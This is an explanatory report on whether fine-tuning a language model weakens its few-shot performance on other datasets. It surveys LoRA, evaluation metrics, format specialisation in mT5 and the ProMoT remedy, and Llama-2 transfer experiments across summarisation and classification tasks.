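# Does fine-tuning a language model on one dataset weaken its few-shot performance on others?

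## Fine-tuning, few-shot prompting and how a loss is measured

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, developers train the network to predict missing or upcoming words in a very large body of text, without a particular use in mind. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025) describes two ways to adapt the pretrained model to a task. Developers can fine-tune it, which means changing the weights using labelled data, or they can leave the weights unchanged and explain the task in the prompt, often with a few worked examples (few-shot prompting).

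People often use both fine-tuning and few-shot prompting on the same model. A company might fine-tune a model on its own support tickets and later ask it to sort product reviews, with some sorted reviews in the prompt as examples. Whether the fine-tuning has made those examples less useful depends a good deal on what one measures.

### What each method does

Fine-tuning starts from an existing model, here called the starting model. This model may have only been pretrained, or it may also have gone through instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on a broad mix of requests and good replies. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the trainer supplies inputs with the desired outputs, and each training step adjusts the weights to make those outputs more probable. Other methods, known as on-policy training, train the model on outputs it generates itself.

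Full fine-tuning updates every weight and produces a second model as large as the first, so keeping a separate one for each task takes a lot of storage.

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is the common method for fine-tuning with fewer computing resources. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each original weight matrix W₀ and train two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W₀ + BA. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, LoRA cut the file saved for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

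Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, with slightly more than two-thirds of the arithmetic per training pass. LoRA is also easy to undo, because subtracting BA restores the starting model. But while the added matrices are in place, they affect how the model processes every input, including inputs from tasks unrelated to the tuning data, so freezing the original weights does not by itself protect old abilities.

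Few-shot prompting changes no weights at all. The user writes a few demonstrations, each an input with its answer, then adds the new input and lets the model continue the text. An invented prompt for sorting reviews might look like this:

```
Review: The zip broke on the second day. Label: negative
Review: Warm, light and worth the price. Label: positive
Review: It arrived late and in the wrong colour. Label: negative
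Review: I have already bought another for my sister. Label:
```

A zero-shot prompt would contain only an instruction and the last review. In-context learning is the model's ability to do better because the prompt includes demonstrations.

Demonstrations can improve accuracy a little or a lot. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3 with as many demonstrations as its context window would hold, typically 10 to 100. Accuracy rose from 64.3% zero-shot to 71.2% few-shot on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and from 14.4% to 41.5% on WebQuestions, another question set. Brown and colleagues suspected that the questions in WebQuestions, or the style of their answers, were unlike GPT-3's pretraining data, which would explain why demonstrations helped more there.

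Demonstrations help partly by showing the model what form the answer should take. LAMBADA tests whether a model can give the last word of a passage, but the passage alone doesn't indicate that the answer must be exactly one word. When Brown and colleagues recast the test as fill-in-the-blank examples, GPT-3 scored 86.4%, compared with 76.2% zero-shot. With only one demonstration it scored 72.5%, lower than with none. Fine-tuning can also teach a model what form an answer should take.

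### Why people use one or the other

Few-shot prompting needs hardly any data and no training run, and one model can serve any number of tasks, but in 2020 it was less accurate than fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues compared the two methods with GPT-3 on textual entailment, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On the MNLI dataset, which has three possible labels, few-shot prompting scored 40.6%, not far above guessing, and fine-tuning scored 89.5%. On the smaller RTE dataset, the scores were 69.0% and 85.4%.

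That gap has narrowed on many tasks as models have improved, but other reasons to fine-tune remain. OpenAI's *Model optimization* guide lists several: training can use more examples than fit in a prompt, later prompts can be shorter and cheaper, private data need not go into every request, and a small model can learn to do one job well enough to replace a large one. OpenAI is nonetheless closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. It shut out organisations new to fine-tuning in May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from the remaining customers on 6 January 2027. Anyone with the hardware can still fine-tune models with public weights, such as the Llama and Qwen families.

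### Moving to another dataset

Nobody fine-tunes a model in order to use it on the very same examples again. There is always some difference between tuning data and later inputs, and dataset shift is the general term for it. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, define it through probability. Write x for an input and y for its correct output. Any dataset then has a joint distribution

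p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x),

where p(x) describes which inputs turn up and p(y | x) describes which output is right for a given input. If only p(x) changes, the task stays the same but the texts differ (covariate shift). If p(y | x) changes, the same text calls for a different answer (label shift). Their example is the phrase "it doesn't run", a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara. Both can change at once.

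Most experiments on fine-tuning sort their tests more coarsely than the formal distinction does, by whether the task has changed. In *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did both kinds of test. To test same-task transfer, they fine-tuned a model on XSum, a collection of news articles with short summaries, and had it summarise texts from PeerRead, a collection of reviews of scientific papers. To test cross-task transfer, they had models tuned on XSum write questions for Socialqa, a dataset about everyday social situations.

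In same-task transfer, the model has already learned roughly what to do, and demonstrations can at best refine its behaviour. In cross-task transfer, the prompt has to steer the model away from the task it was fine-tuned on, and demonstrations may be the only indication of the new task. A result from one setting is therefore weak evidence about the other.

### The original worry

Brown and colleagues argued early on that fine-tuning can teach a large model accidental regularities that hold only in the tuning data, because the model has a great deal of capacity and the dataset is often narrow. The model may then score well on a benchmark drawn from the same source while doing worse on the underlying task. They listed as one advantage of few-shot prompting that it carries less risk of learning an "overly narrow distribution" from a large but narrow dataset.

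This was an argument, supported by earlier work on other models. Brown and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-3, so they had no before-and-after comparison. They also feared that a tuned model would do its own task badly on unfamiliar data, which is a different worry from the one in this report's title. They did not claim that it would lose the ability to use demonstrations. That claim became prominent later. Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026) state in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* that developers fine-tune models to work without demonstrations, and that this can degrade in-context learning and so limit the model on tasks outside the tuning data.

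Evidence was slow to appear. Hupkes and colleagues reviewed more than 400 papers on generalisation and noted that few researchers who tuned a model on one set of tasks and tested it on another compared its scores with and without the tuning, although they could easily have done so.

### Three things "erosion" can mean

In a hypothetical example, a model scores 50% on dataset B zero-shot and 70% with four demonstrations. Someone then fine-tunes it on dataset A and repeats both tests on B.

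| Model | Zero-shot on B | Four demonstrations on B | Gain from demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| After fine-tuning on A | 68% | 69% | 1 point |

Whether fine-tuning has weakened few-shot performance here depends on the measure. The few-shot score fell only from 70% to 69%, a difference that could easily be noise. But the gain from demonstrations, which is the few-shot score minus the zero-shot score, has almost disappeared because the zero-shot score rose by 18 points. Fine-tuning therefore helps someone who would rather not write demonstrations, and makes no noticeable difference to someone who always puts four in the prompt.

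The drop from 20 points to 1 could mean that the model has stopped learning from its prompt. It could also mean that the demonstrations have little left to add, because the model already learned from dataset A what they used to convey, for instance that the answer should be a single word. These explanations could be distinguished with a test that zero-shot knowledge cannot solve, such as a version of B with arbitrary labels whose meaning only the demonstrations reveal. A model that still learns from its prompt would do better on this test with demonstrations than without.

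A loss can also mean lower scores on abilities unrelated to the tuning, with or without demonstrations. A severe case is called catastrophic forgetting. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), fine-tuning models to update their knowledge lowered scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, by roughly 8 to 15 points. Scores on MMLU and GPQA, two tests built from exam-style questions, barely moved, so testing on MMLU alone would have missed the damage. The skills that suffered were those the models had acquired after pretraining, and the more a skill had improved in that later stage, the more it tended to drop (a correlation of about 0.9). These results don't show whether the models became worse at using demonstrations.

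### When the gain is small to begin with

Fine-tuning can shrink a model's gain from demonstrations only if the model had one to begin with, and many recent models do not, at least in mathematics. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and other families on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH, using demonstrations that included worked reasoning. In most configurations, the models did as well or better without demonstrations. Older models, including Llama-2-7B and Qwen-7B, still improved markedly with them. A 2025 model that ignores demonstrations after fine-tuning may therefore have ignored them before.

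Cheng and colleagues also found that some of the apparent benefit of demonstrations came from a scoring error. The prompt told the models to put the final answer inside a box command, but common evaluation scripts for GSM8K took the last number in the output as the answer, so they marked many correct zero-shot answers wrong. Demonstrations led the models to use a format that the scripts could read, which made their arithmetic seem better. Once the scripts were changed to read the boxed answer, the zero-shot scores rose above all the uncorrected few-shot scores. Fine-tuning can also change how a model formats its answers, so its score can rise or fall without any change in its ability to solve the problems.

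The choice of demonstrations also adds noise to few-shot scores. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a pretrained model, found that the quality and length of demonstrations could substantially change scores on reasoning tests, and that the effect differed between models. A fair comparison of a model before and after fine-tuning has to use the same demonstrations in the same order. Even then, a prompt may suit one version better than the other, so using several sets of demonstrations is safer than using one.

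### How the tests keep score

Accuracy is the share of test items that the model gets right. In classification, the tester can either let the model write freely and read its answer, or compare the probabilities it assigns to the permitted labels and take the highest. Yang and colleagues used the second method, which hides one kind of damage. A model that ranks the right label first gets credit even if it would have written a paragraph instead of a label. In *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026), for example, a small Qwen model told to return only a letter gave worked solutions 4.0% of the time before maths tuning and 75.6% afterwards, an instance of format specialisation.

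Exact match is stricter, counting an output as correct only if it matches a reference answer word for word, usually ignoring capitals and punctuation. If the reference answer is "Paris", the output "The answer is Paris" is marked wrong. Exact match suits short factual answers, but a change of format can make a correct answer score zero.

Translations and summaries have many acceptable wordings, so testers measure overlap with a reference text. BLEU, the usual metric for translation, calculates the proportions of the output's single words and two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference. It takes the geometric mean of these four proportions over the whole test set and lowers the score if the output is too short. ROUGE is the usual family of metrics for summaries. One of them, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order,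 allowing gaps, and compares its length with the lengths of the two texts.

If the reference is "the council closed the bridge on Monday" and the output is "the council shut the bridge on Monday", six of the seven words match in order, so ROUGE-L is 6/7, or about 0.86. For BLEU, six of the seven single words and four of the six adjacent word pairs match. Exact match gives zero, although the meaning is the same. BLEU and ROUGE-L can also miss errors in meaning, since both scores would be the same if the output said "opened" instead of "shut".

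## mT5 trained on one task: few-shot answers collapse into the training format

Wang, Si and colleagues at UCLA and Google compared a model's few-shot performance before and after fine-tuning, which Brown and colleagues had not done. In *Preserving In-Context Learning Ability in Large Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022), they fine-tuned the model on one task and then gave it demonstrations of quite different tasks. Most of its few-shot scores fell to almost zero. The paper appeared at a conference in 2024 as *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*.

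Wang and colleagues started from mT5 XXL, a 13-billion-parameter Google model from 2020, pretrained on text in many languages. They fine-tuned one copy on the entailment set RTE, with True and False as the answers, another on English-to-French translation, and another on OpenbookQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with the answers A to D. Training ran for up to 1,000 steps of 64 examples each. A full run goes through RTE's 2,490 examples about 26 times but covers less than half a per cent of the 15.8 million English–French sentence pairs, so repeated examples can't explain what happened to the translation model.

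### What the model lost

Fine-tuning raised RTE accuracy from 47.65% to 92.06% and English–French BLEU from 1.98 to 41.80. Wang and colleagues then ran eight other tests with one demonstration in the prompt. CB is another entailment set, with "Neither" as a third option, and WiC tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The researchers scored answers on TriviaQA and WebQuestions by exact match, translations by BLEU, and summaries by ROUGE-2, which counts two-word sequences shared with a reference.

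| Test, with one demonstration | Starting model | Tuned on RTE | Tuned on OpenbookQA | Tuned on English–French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB (entailment) | 46.43 | 73.21 | 0.00 | 16.07 |
| WiC (word meaning) | 49.69 | 50.00 | 0.00 | 50.63 |
| TriviaQA | 17.58 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3.20 |
| WebQuestions | 9.70 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| English–German | 3.97 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| English–Romanian | 1.82 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.53 |
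| XSum (summaries) | 6.41 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| WikiLingua (summaries) | 4.59 | 0.00 | 0.00 | below 0.1 |
| Normalised average | 17.52 | 15.43 | 0.00 | 9.15 |

The "normalised average" is the mean of the eight scores, and it hides most of the damage from training on RTE. It fell by only two points because a 27-point rise on CB made up for a collapse on six other tests. That rise is less reliable than it looks, because it reflects 15 more correct answers on a 56-item validation set.

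Extra demonstrations did not help. With four in the prompt, the RTE-tuned model scored 0.11% on TriviaQA, compared with 19.02% for the starting model. Wang and colleagues give no zero-shot scores for the eight tests, so readers cannot calculate how much demonstrations helped before tuning. Where the tuned model's few-shot score is zero, demonstrations did not improve it.

### Format specialisation

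Most of the zeros occur because the model answers in the RTE format, with "True" or "False". Wang and colleagues found that after 300 steps of RTE tuning, the model answered TriviaQA questions this way 90% of the time, although each prompt contained a demonstration with an ordinary answer. After 500 steps, more than 99% of its translations into German were also "True" or "False". The model also wrote "True" when the prompt contained a demonstration of summarising and an article about the racing driver Lewis Hamilton.

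Wang and colleagues call this format specialisation. They use "format" to mean the shared features that distinguish the training answers from other possible outputs, such as a fixed set of labels, a language, a typical length or a style of punctuation. Nearly every training example has these features, so the model can learn them without using the input.

The results for OpenbookQA fit this account especially well. WiC has two possible answers, so blind guessing would get about half the questions right, as the starting model did. The score of zero after tuning on OpenbookQA is very unlikely unless the model gave neither answer. Tuning on RTE did not harm WiC performance in this way, because both tests use True and False as answers.

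Fine-tuning on English–French translation trains the model on a looser format, and the errors varied more. The tuned model wrote French when prompted for German or for an English summary. It also copied its input. Given a WebQuestions item about where Harley-Davidson has its headquarters, it repeated the question, added "A: Milwaukee, Wisconsin" and then kept repeating questions. Exact match scores this output as wrong even though it contains the right answer.

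To find out when the model learns the format, Wang and colleagues made a copy of RTE with the answers shuffled at random, so that they no longer had anything to do with the sentences. A model can learn from this copy that answers are True or False, but it can't learn to recognise entailment. They then compared two gradients, meaning the directions in which a training step would move the weights. One, g, came from the real data, and the other, g_format, from the shuffled data with the same inputs. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions agree:

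cos(g, g_format) = (g · g_format) / (‖g‖ ‖g_format‖).

The agreement between the two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. In the last layer of mT5's decoder, it was close to 1 before tuning began and about 0.3 after 500 steps. At the start, training on real answers changed the weights in almost the same way as training on meaningless ones. The agreement dropped markedly after about 300 steps, when the share of True and False answers had stopped rising.

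The chain rule of probability shows why this should happen. Write F for the set of permitted answers, here True and False. For an input x with the correct answer y, the quantity that training reduces is

−log p(y | x) = −log p(F | x) − log p(y | x, F).

The first term is large when the model seldom answers in the right format, and it doesn't depend on which answer is correct. The second is large when the model favors the wrong answer of the two. If a model gives True and False a combined probability of 1%, split evenly between them, the first term is 4.6 and the second is 0.7, so the early training signal is mostly about format. Examples whose answer is True also push the model's choice between the two answers in the opposite direction from examples whose answer is False, so their effects on the second term partly cancel, while all examples push the model toward the right format.

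The gradients should therefore agree at the start for any model that rarely answers True or False. The test shows the order of learning, but not that learning the format causes the losses elsewhere. To test that, Wang and colleagues needed a way to train on RTE without building its format into the weights.

### Putting the format in a removable prompt

Their method is called ProMoT, short for "prompt tuning with model tuning", and it relies on a soft prompt. A model turns each word of an ordinary prompt into a vector, a list of numbers. A soft prompt skips the words and consists of vectors alone, in this case 100 of them, which training adjusts as if they were weights. ProMoT works as follows:

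1. Freeze the model and train the soft prompt on the task, for up to 5,000 steps.
2. Freeze the soft prompt, leave it in front of every input, and fine-tune the model's weights for up to 1,000 steps.
3. Keep the soft prompt for tasks in the trained format, and remove it for all others.

By the second stage, the soft prompt already makes the model answer True or False, so the weights can change in other ways. Removing the prompt should then remove the format.

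Wang and colleagues compared ProMoT with several simpler methods on RTE. The scores outside RTE are again for one demonstration.

| Training on RTE | RTE | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | English–German | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.65 | 17.58 | 9.70 | 3.97 | 6.41 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 92.06 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Standard, with one demonstration in every training input | 90.97 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
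| Soft prompt and weights trained together | 90.97 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random soft prompt, never trained | 92.06 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ProMoT | 92.78 | 17.64 | 11.07 | 2.02 | 7.02 |
| ProMoT, with one demonstration in every training input | 93.86 | 17.82 | 10.14 | 2.26 | 6.94 |

ProMoT preserved the model's question answering without hurting its performance on RTE. The comparisons with a random prompt and with joint training show that the soft prompt has to learn the format before the weights are fine-tuned, because adding vectors in front of the input does not help by itself.

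Adding a demonstration to each training input might seem the obvious way to preserve few-shot prompting, but on RTE it failed completely. The likely reason is that the demonstrations came from the same task and also ended in True or False, so the model never had to work out the format from them. (Training with demonstrations has gone better in translation.)

Some damage remained with ProMoT. BLEU for German fell by about half with one demonstration, and from 8.83 to 3.69 with four. Wang and colleagues put more emphasis on the summaries, which were slightly better than the starting model's. They suggest that RTE taught the model to stick to the facts of a text. In the Hamilton example, the starting model did name the wrong Grand Prix and the ProMoT model named the right one, but a rise of 0.6 points in ROUGE-2 is weak evidence for their explanation.

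The translation results are better evidence of transfer. After English–French training with ProMoT and a demonstration in each input, BLEU rose from 3.97 to 16.14 for German and from 1.82 to 17.57 for Romanian. Standard fine-tuning had lowered both scores. The XSum summarization score still fell with ProMoT, from 6.41 to 3.41.

On RTE, ProMoT might protect the model merely because the soft prompt leaves little for the second stage to add. The soft prompt alone reaches 91.34%, only two validation items short of standard fine-tuning, so it has clearly learned most of the task along with the format. This does not explain the German and Romanian scores, which could not have risen so far with the soft prompt removed unless the second stage had usefully changed the weights.

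Wang and colleagues also tried LoRA instead of the soft prompt in the first stage of English–French training, but it preserved less of the model's few-shot performance on other tasks. The model scored about 5% on TriviaQA, compared with 13.63% with a soft prompt in the same comparison, and BLEU for German stayed below 2.

Mixing two tasks in the training data protected some abilities without any soft prompt. After standard fine-tuning on RTE and English–French together, the model scored 15.76% on TriviaQA with one demonstration and 9.70% on WebQuestions, the same as the starting model. Training on either task alone had reduced both scores to almost zero. With two formats in the data, the model has to use the input to tell which one applies, which may have kept it responsive to prompts in a third format. But scores still fell to 0.88 on translation into German and 0.44 on XSum. ProMoT, with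 a separate soft prompt for each task, brought German to 18.83 and XSum to 4.50. It raised the mean of the eight scores to 25.88, compared with 20.06 for the standard mixture and 17.52 before tuning.

### How far the mT5 result reaches

mT5 was a poor few-shot learner to begin with. It was at chance on WiC and could barely translate, so several of the zeros stand for small absolute losses. XSum even got worse with more demonstrations, dropping from 6.41 with one to 2.35 with four. One possible reason is that the tests cut summarisation inputs off at 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), which leaves little room for five articles.

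The loss on TriviaQA matters more, and it also occurred in a stronger model. T5.1.1 XXL, which Google pretrained on English, fell from 34.15% to 0.02% on TriviaQA after fine-tuning on RTE, but only to 33.86% with ProMoT.

PaLM 8B, a Google model from 2022, held up better. It is the only model tested with the decoder-only design of GPT-3 and most current language models, which generate text by continuing their input. After English–French tuning, its score fell from 44.69% to 37.09% on TriviaQA and from 13.02% to 11.91% on WebQuestions. Translation in other languages suffered much more, with German falling from 23.85 to 3.77 BLEU and Romanian from 19.89 to 4.02. Wang and colleagues report no RTE tuning for PaLM, so their results don't show whether a decoder-only model would also answer everything with True or False.

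All the mT5 runs used a learning rate of 0.001, the default for that model family. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, so a smaller one might have done less harm. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin et al., 2026) recommends a small learning rate for a better balance between new and old abilities.

For standard English–French tuning with a BLEU of 41.80, the TriviaQA score is 3.20 in one table and 0.03 in another, with no explanation. Performance collapses either way, but small differences between methods deserve some caution. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that no theory guarantees how much of the format a soft prompt will absorb, and that they tested no model above 15 billion parameters.

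### Newer models

Later studies have repeatedly found format specialisation. Yang and colleagues saw Llama-2 models output only labels after tuning on classification. Instruction-tuned models from 2025 show a subtler effect, adopting the length and style of the training answers.

Shi, Kou and Zhou (*InstructReplay*, 2026) taught new facts to SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini using 9,600 questions with answers of about 30 tokens. Before this training, the models' answers to general instructions averaged about 340 tokens. After 300 training steps, the typical answer on IFEval, an instruction-following test, fell from 190 words to 20. When asked for a letter, all in lower case, urging a friend to vote, the tuned SmolLM3 wrote "Please go and vote in the upcoming election."

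Scores on the four tests that require a written answer fell by 35 points on average. The MMLU score, which Shi and colleagues calculated by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, fell by 0.4 points. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, the share of answers that the scoring program couldn't read rose from 6% to 45%. Length was only part of the problem, since on IFEval the models lost 11 points on instructions about length but at least 55 on instructions about structure or specific content. The experiment confirms the format problem, but it didn't test few-shot prompting directly because it didn't measure how much demonstrations help.

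The remedy in *InstructReplay* keeps the old kinds of answer in the training. Before tuning, the model answers 9,600 general instructions. During tuning, the training loss is

L = L_facts + 0.25 · L_replay,

where L_replay measures how far the model's next-token probabilities on those saved answers have moved from the starting model's. The average decline over the five tests shrank from 28.1 points to 2.4, and the models learned the new facts about as well. It mattered that the answers were the model's own. In a simpler variant that trained on the saved text directly, the decline was 3.1 points with the model's own answers and 7.5 with answers from the instruction dataset.

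*Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* reports experiments that come closer to ProMoT's idea of keeping the format separate. Each step of maths training makes openings such as "To solve this" more likely, and the bare letter that a multiple-choice test requires slightly less likely. Ignoring the training tokens that clashed most with the model's predictions did little to stop this drift, because no single step caused it. Using a different answer format for the maths training from the one needed in use did help. The needed format largely survived, and the model still learned the maths. Swapping the two formats also switched which one was damaged.

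The wording of the training instruction can also affect forgetting. In *Training Prompt Matters*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tuned Llama-2 and Qwen3 models on a task using its original instruction and 20 paraphrases. All the versions did about equally well on the task but differed widely in how much they forgot of an earlier one. Forgetting tended to be lower with paraphrases under which the model already assigned the training answers a higher probability. This resembles the second stage of ProMoT, where the prompt conveys much of the task before the weights change. Choosing the best paraphrase for each task in a sequence raised average final scores by only 0.2 to 5 points.

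All of these results could occur without the model losing what it knew. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) describes format specialisation as a form of forgetting that starts early and may leave deeper knowledge intact. Answer format does not obviously explain some other losses. In *New News* (2025), Qwen2.5 models learned news items through fine-tuning. As they got better at answering questions from memory, they sometimes got worse at answering with the news in the prompt. The prompts supplied facts, so the result is more about using context in general than about learning from demonstrations.

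He and Hu (2026), in *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough*, isolated learning from demonstrations. They gave Llama-2-7B two classes with arbitrary labels and compared the probabilities it assigned to each label. Before tuning, the model favored the correct label 66.9% of the time with correct demonstrations and 36.3% with the labels swapped, a difference of 30.6 points (95% CI 23.1 to 37.9). After full fine-tuning on a broad mixture of instructions, the rates were 62.3% and 43.5%, a difference of 18.8 points (95% CI 11.5 to 26.0). The intervals overlap, so the size of the decline is uncertain, but the tuned model was clearly still learning from its prompt.

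## Llama-2 trained on one dataset and tested on others

The mT5 models were tested on tasks quite unlike those they were trained on. Many users instead apply a tuned model to new data for the same task, for example by tuning it on one set of product reviews and then classifying reviews from another shop. Yang and colleagues tested Llama-2 in both situations and compared each tuned model with the starting model, with and without demonstrations. On new datasets for the same task, the tuned models usually classified as well as the starting model or better, but they wrote worse summaries and questions.

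### One model and five tasks

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of Llama-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023, for two generation tasks and three classification tasks, using one dataset for each.

| Task | Tuned on | Similar test sets | Shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | XSum | XSum, XLSum | PeerRead, CNN/DailyMail |
| Question generation | Socialqa | Socialqa | Tweetqa, Sciqa |
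| Sentiment | Amazon | Amazon, AmazonFood | SST2, Yelp |
| Paraphrase detection | Paws | Paws | QQP, STS-B |
| Entailment | MNLI | MNLI (two test sets) | RTE, GPTNLI |

In question generation, the model writes a question to match a given passage and answer. In paraphrase detection, it decides whether two sentences mean the same thing.

The researchers trained each copy on 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000 examples, with two passes through the data and a learning rate of 0.002. They then tested it zero-shot and with demonstrations. Generation tasks used one, two or four demonstrations, and classification tasks used two to seven, with every label appearing at least once. They scored generation by ROUGE-L and classification by label probabilities.

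Yang and colleagues do not say whether they updated all the weights or used something like LoRA. They used the AdamW optimiser, which early in training moves each trained weight by roughly the learning rate at every step. By the end of training, the weights had moved by only about 0.0001 on average, a twentieth of one such step. The researchers therefore probably froze most of the weights, unless increases and decreases cancelled out in that average.

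### Similar datasets

The tuned models without demonstrations beat the starting model with demonstrations on most of the similar test sets (XLSum, Socialqa, Paws and both MNLI sets). They did slightly worse than the starting model on the two sets of Amazon reviews. Llama-2 was already good at judging sentiment zero-shot, so tuning had little room to improve it.

Extra training data helped more on some datasets than on others. Accuracy on Paws rose from 81.6% with 2,000 examples to 93.2% with 4,000, while scores on XSum hardly changed. Going from 4,000 to 6,000 examples made little difference and sometimes lowered the score.

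Adding demonstrations to the prompt helped the tuned models little and often made them worse, whereas the original model tended to improve with each one. Yang and colleagues conclude that a model tuned on enough data becomes less able to benefit from in-context learning. But a tuned model may already have learned what it would otherwise learn from the demonstrations. The paper omits the original model's zero-shot scores on XSum, XLSum and Socialqa because the model could barely do these tasks without demonstrations, so readers can't calculate how much the gain from demonstrations shrank on those tasks.

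Redundancy doesn't explain why demonstrations sometimes lowered the score, though, since an example that adds no information should make no difference. The score may have dropped because the models were tuned only on prompts with a single input, and a prompt with demonstrations contains several. The drop matters little in practice for someone who stays this close to the tuning data, because the tuned model does well without demonstrations.

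### Shifted datasets

The generation results on shifted datasets show a more serious loss. On PeerRead, CNN/DailyMail, Tweetqa and Sciqa, the tuned models scored below the starting model however many demonstrations the prompt contained. A user who always writes demonstrations would therefore have done better with the untuned model. Training on more examples brought no improvement on three of the four sets. (The paper shows most of its scores only in charts, so the direction of these results is clearer than their size.)

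In classification, by contrast, the tuned models consistently beat the starting model on QQP, STS-B, RTE and GPTNLI. On the sentiment datasets SST2 and Yelp, their best scores roughly equalled the starting model's, but their performance varied more with the number of demonstrations.

### Other tasks and other prompts

Yang and colleagues used the models tuned on 2,000 examples for the cross-task tests. The models tuned on classification scored almost zero on summarisation and question generation because they mostly answered with labels. This is the same format specialisation seen in mT5.

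The other combinations followed no obvious pattern. Tuning on Amazon reviews lowered accuracy on MNLI, while tuning on XSum raised it considerably. Tuning on Socialqa made summaries of XSum articles worse, but tuning on XSum had little effect on Socialqa. The scoring may overstate how well models tuned on generation tasks did here, since a model tuned on XSum could rank the right label first but would have written a summary if asked to generate an answer.

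Part of the damage depended on the wording of the prompt. All the training prompts began with three hash signs and the word "Input". In the sentiment task, a review came next, followed by the word "Sentiment". Summarisation prompts had the same layout but ended in "Summary", so they closely resembled the prompts used to tune the model on Amazon reviews. Yang and colleagues therefore tried a second set of prompts with different openings, such as a request to read the following text and provide a summary. With these, the Amazon model began to summarise XSum articles, so it must have kept some ability to summarise that the old prompt did not bring out. The new prompts did not restore its performance on Socialqa, and the paper does not explain the difference.

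Shi and colleagues compared paraphrases of training prompts and found that the wording affected performance on new tasks as well as forgetting. On a task the model had never trained on, scores for Llama-2-7b-chat differed by up to 110% of the score that the original instruction produced. Training with one paraphrase of an instruction to summarise Amazon reviews left performance on the new task 55% below that level, and another left it 52% above. Wordings that preserved performance on an earlier task also tended to help with new ones. Yang and colleagues trained with a single wording for each task, so some of the erratic cross-task results may be due to the wording rather than the dataset.

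### Putting demonstrations into the training data

Yang and colleagues also put one or two demonstrations before each training input, so that training prompts resembled few-shot prompts. On generation tasks, this worked at least as well as ordinary fine-tuning on the training dataset's own test set, and better on other datasets. On PeerRead, a model trained on XSum with one demonstration per input outperformed both the ordinary fine-tuned model and the starting model. On Sciqa, training with two demonstrations per input beat ordinary fine-tuning but still fell short of the starting model. The method also improved transfer to other tasks. Models trained on Socialqa this way did better on MNLI and Paws than either the starting model or the ordinary fine-tuned one.

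The comparison with the starting model slightly favours the tuned models, because the researchers report each tuned model's best result from several zero-shot and few-shot tests but list the starting model's scores with one and two demonstrations separately. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two ways of tuning.

The researchers suggest that demonstrations lead the model to use its existing knowledge, so training changes its weights less. On XSum, the average change was 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ with ordinary tuning and 8.03 × 10⁻⁵ with demonstrations, about a fifth less. On Socialqa, it was only 7% less with demonstrations (7.95 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 8.54 × 10⁻⁵). These figures cover only two datasets, and an average over billions of weights is a crude guide to which abilities have changed. The paper gives no such figures for classification, where the method did not help and the explanation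 could have been tested well.

Classification models trained with demonstrations generally did worse than ordinary tuned models on their own dataset. On shifted datasets, they generally beat the starting model but still trailed ordinary tuning. Their training loss also stayed higher. Yang and colleagues suspect that the models learned to copy a label from the demonstrations, which together included every possible label, instead of working it out from the input. Training with demonstrations did make the classification models better at generation than the ordinary tuned models, but those had done very poorly. With mT5 and RTE, training with demonstrations had made no difference.

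Later work suggests that the choice of training demonstrations matters a good deal. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) tuned four Llama, Qwen and Mistral models on translation, and also ran experiments on turning questions into database queries and on parsing requests in several languages. They varied how closely the demonstrations resembled the input, both in training and in testing. In translation, ordinary tuning made the models worse than their starting versions when the prompt contained a close match to the input. Training with randomly chosen demonstrations made this problem worse, and the models used the prompt steadily less as training went on. When every training prompt contained the most similar demonstrations available, the models kept using their prompts, but they did worse in most settings on inputs without a close match and were more likely to copy from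 the prompt. Mixing random and similar demonstrations avoided both problems.

A model trained with demonstrations can therefore score well while learning little from the demonstrations in its prompt. The PeerRead result shows that the method improved summaries of unfamiliar text, but not whether the model still used its demonstrations as it had before fine-tuning.

### Why classification transferred better

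Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the range of possible answers. A classifier chooses from a short, fixed list, so it can easily apply what it learned from one dataset to another. Good summaries and questions can take many forms, and those in a new dataset may look nothing like the ones in training.

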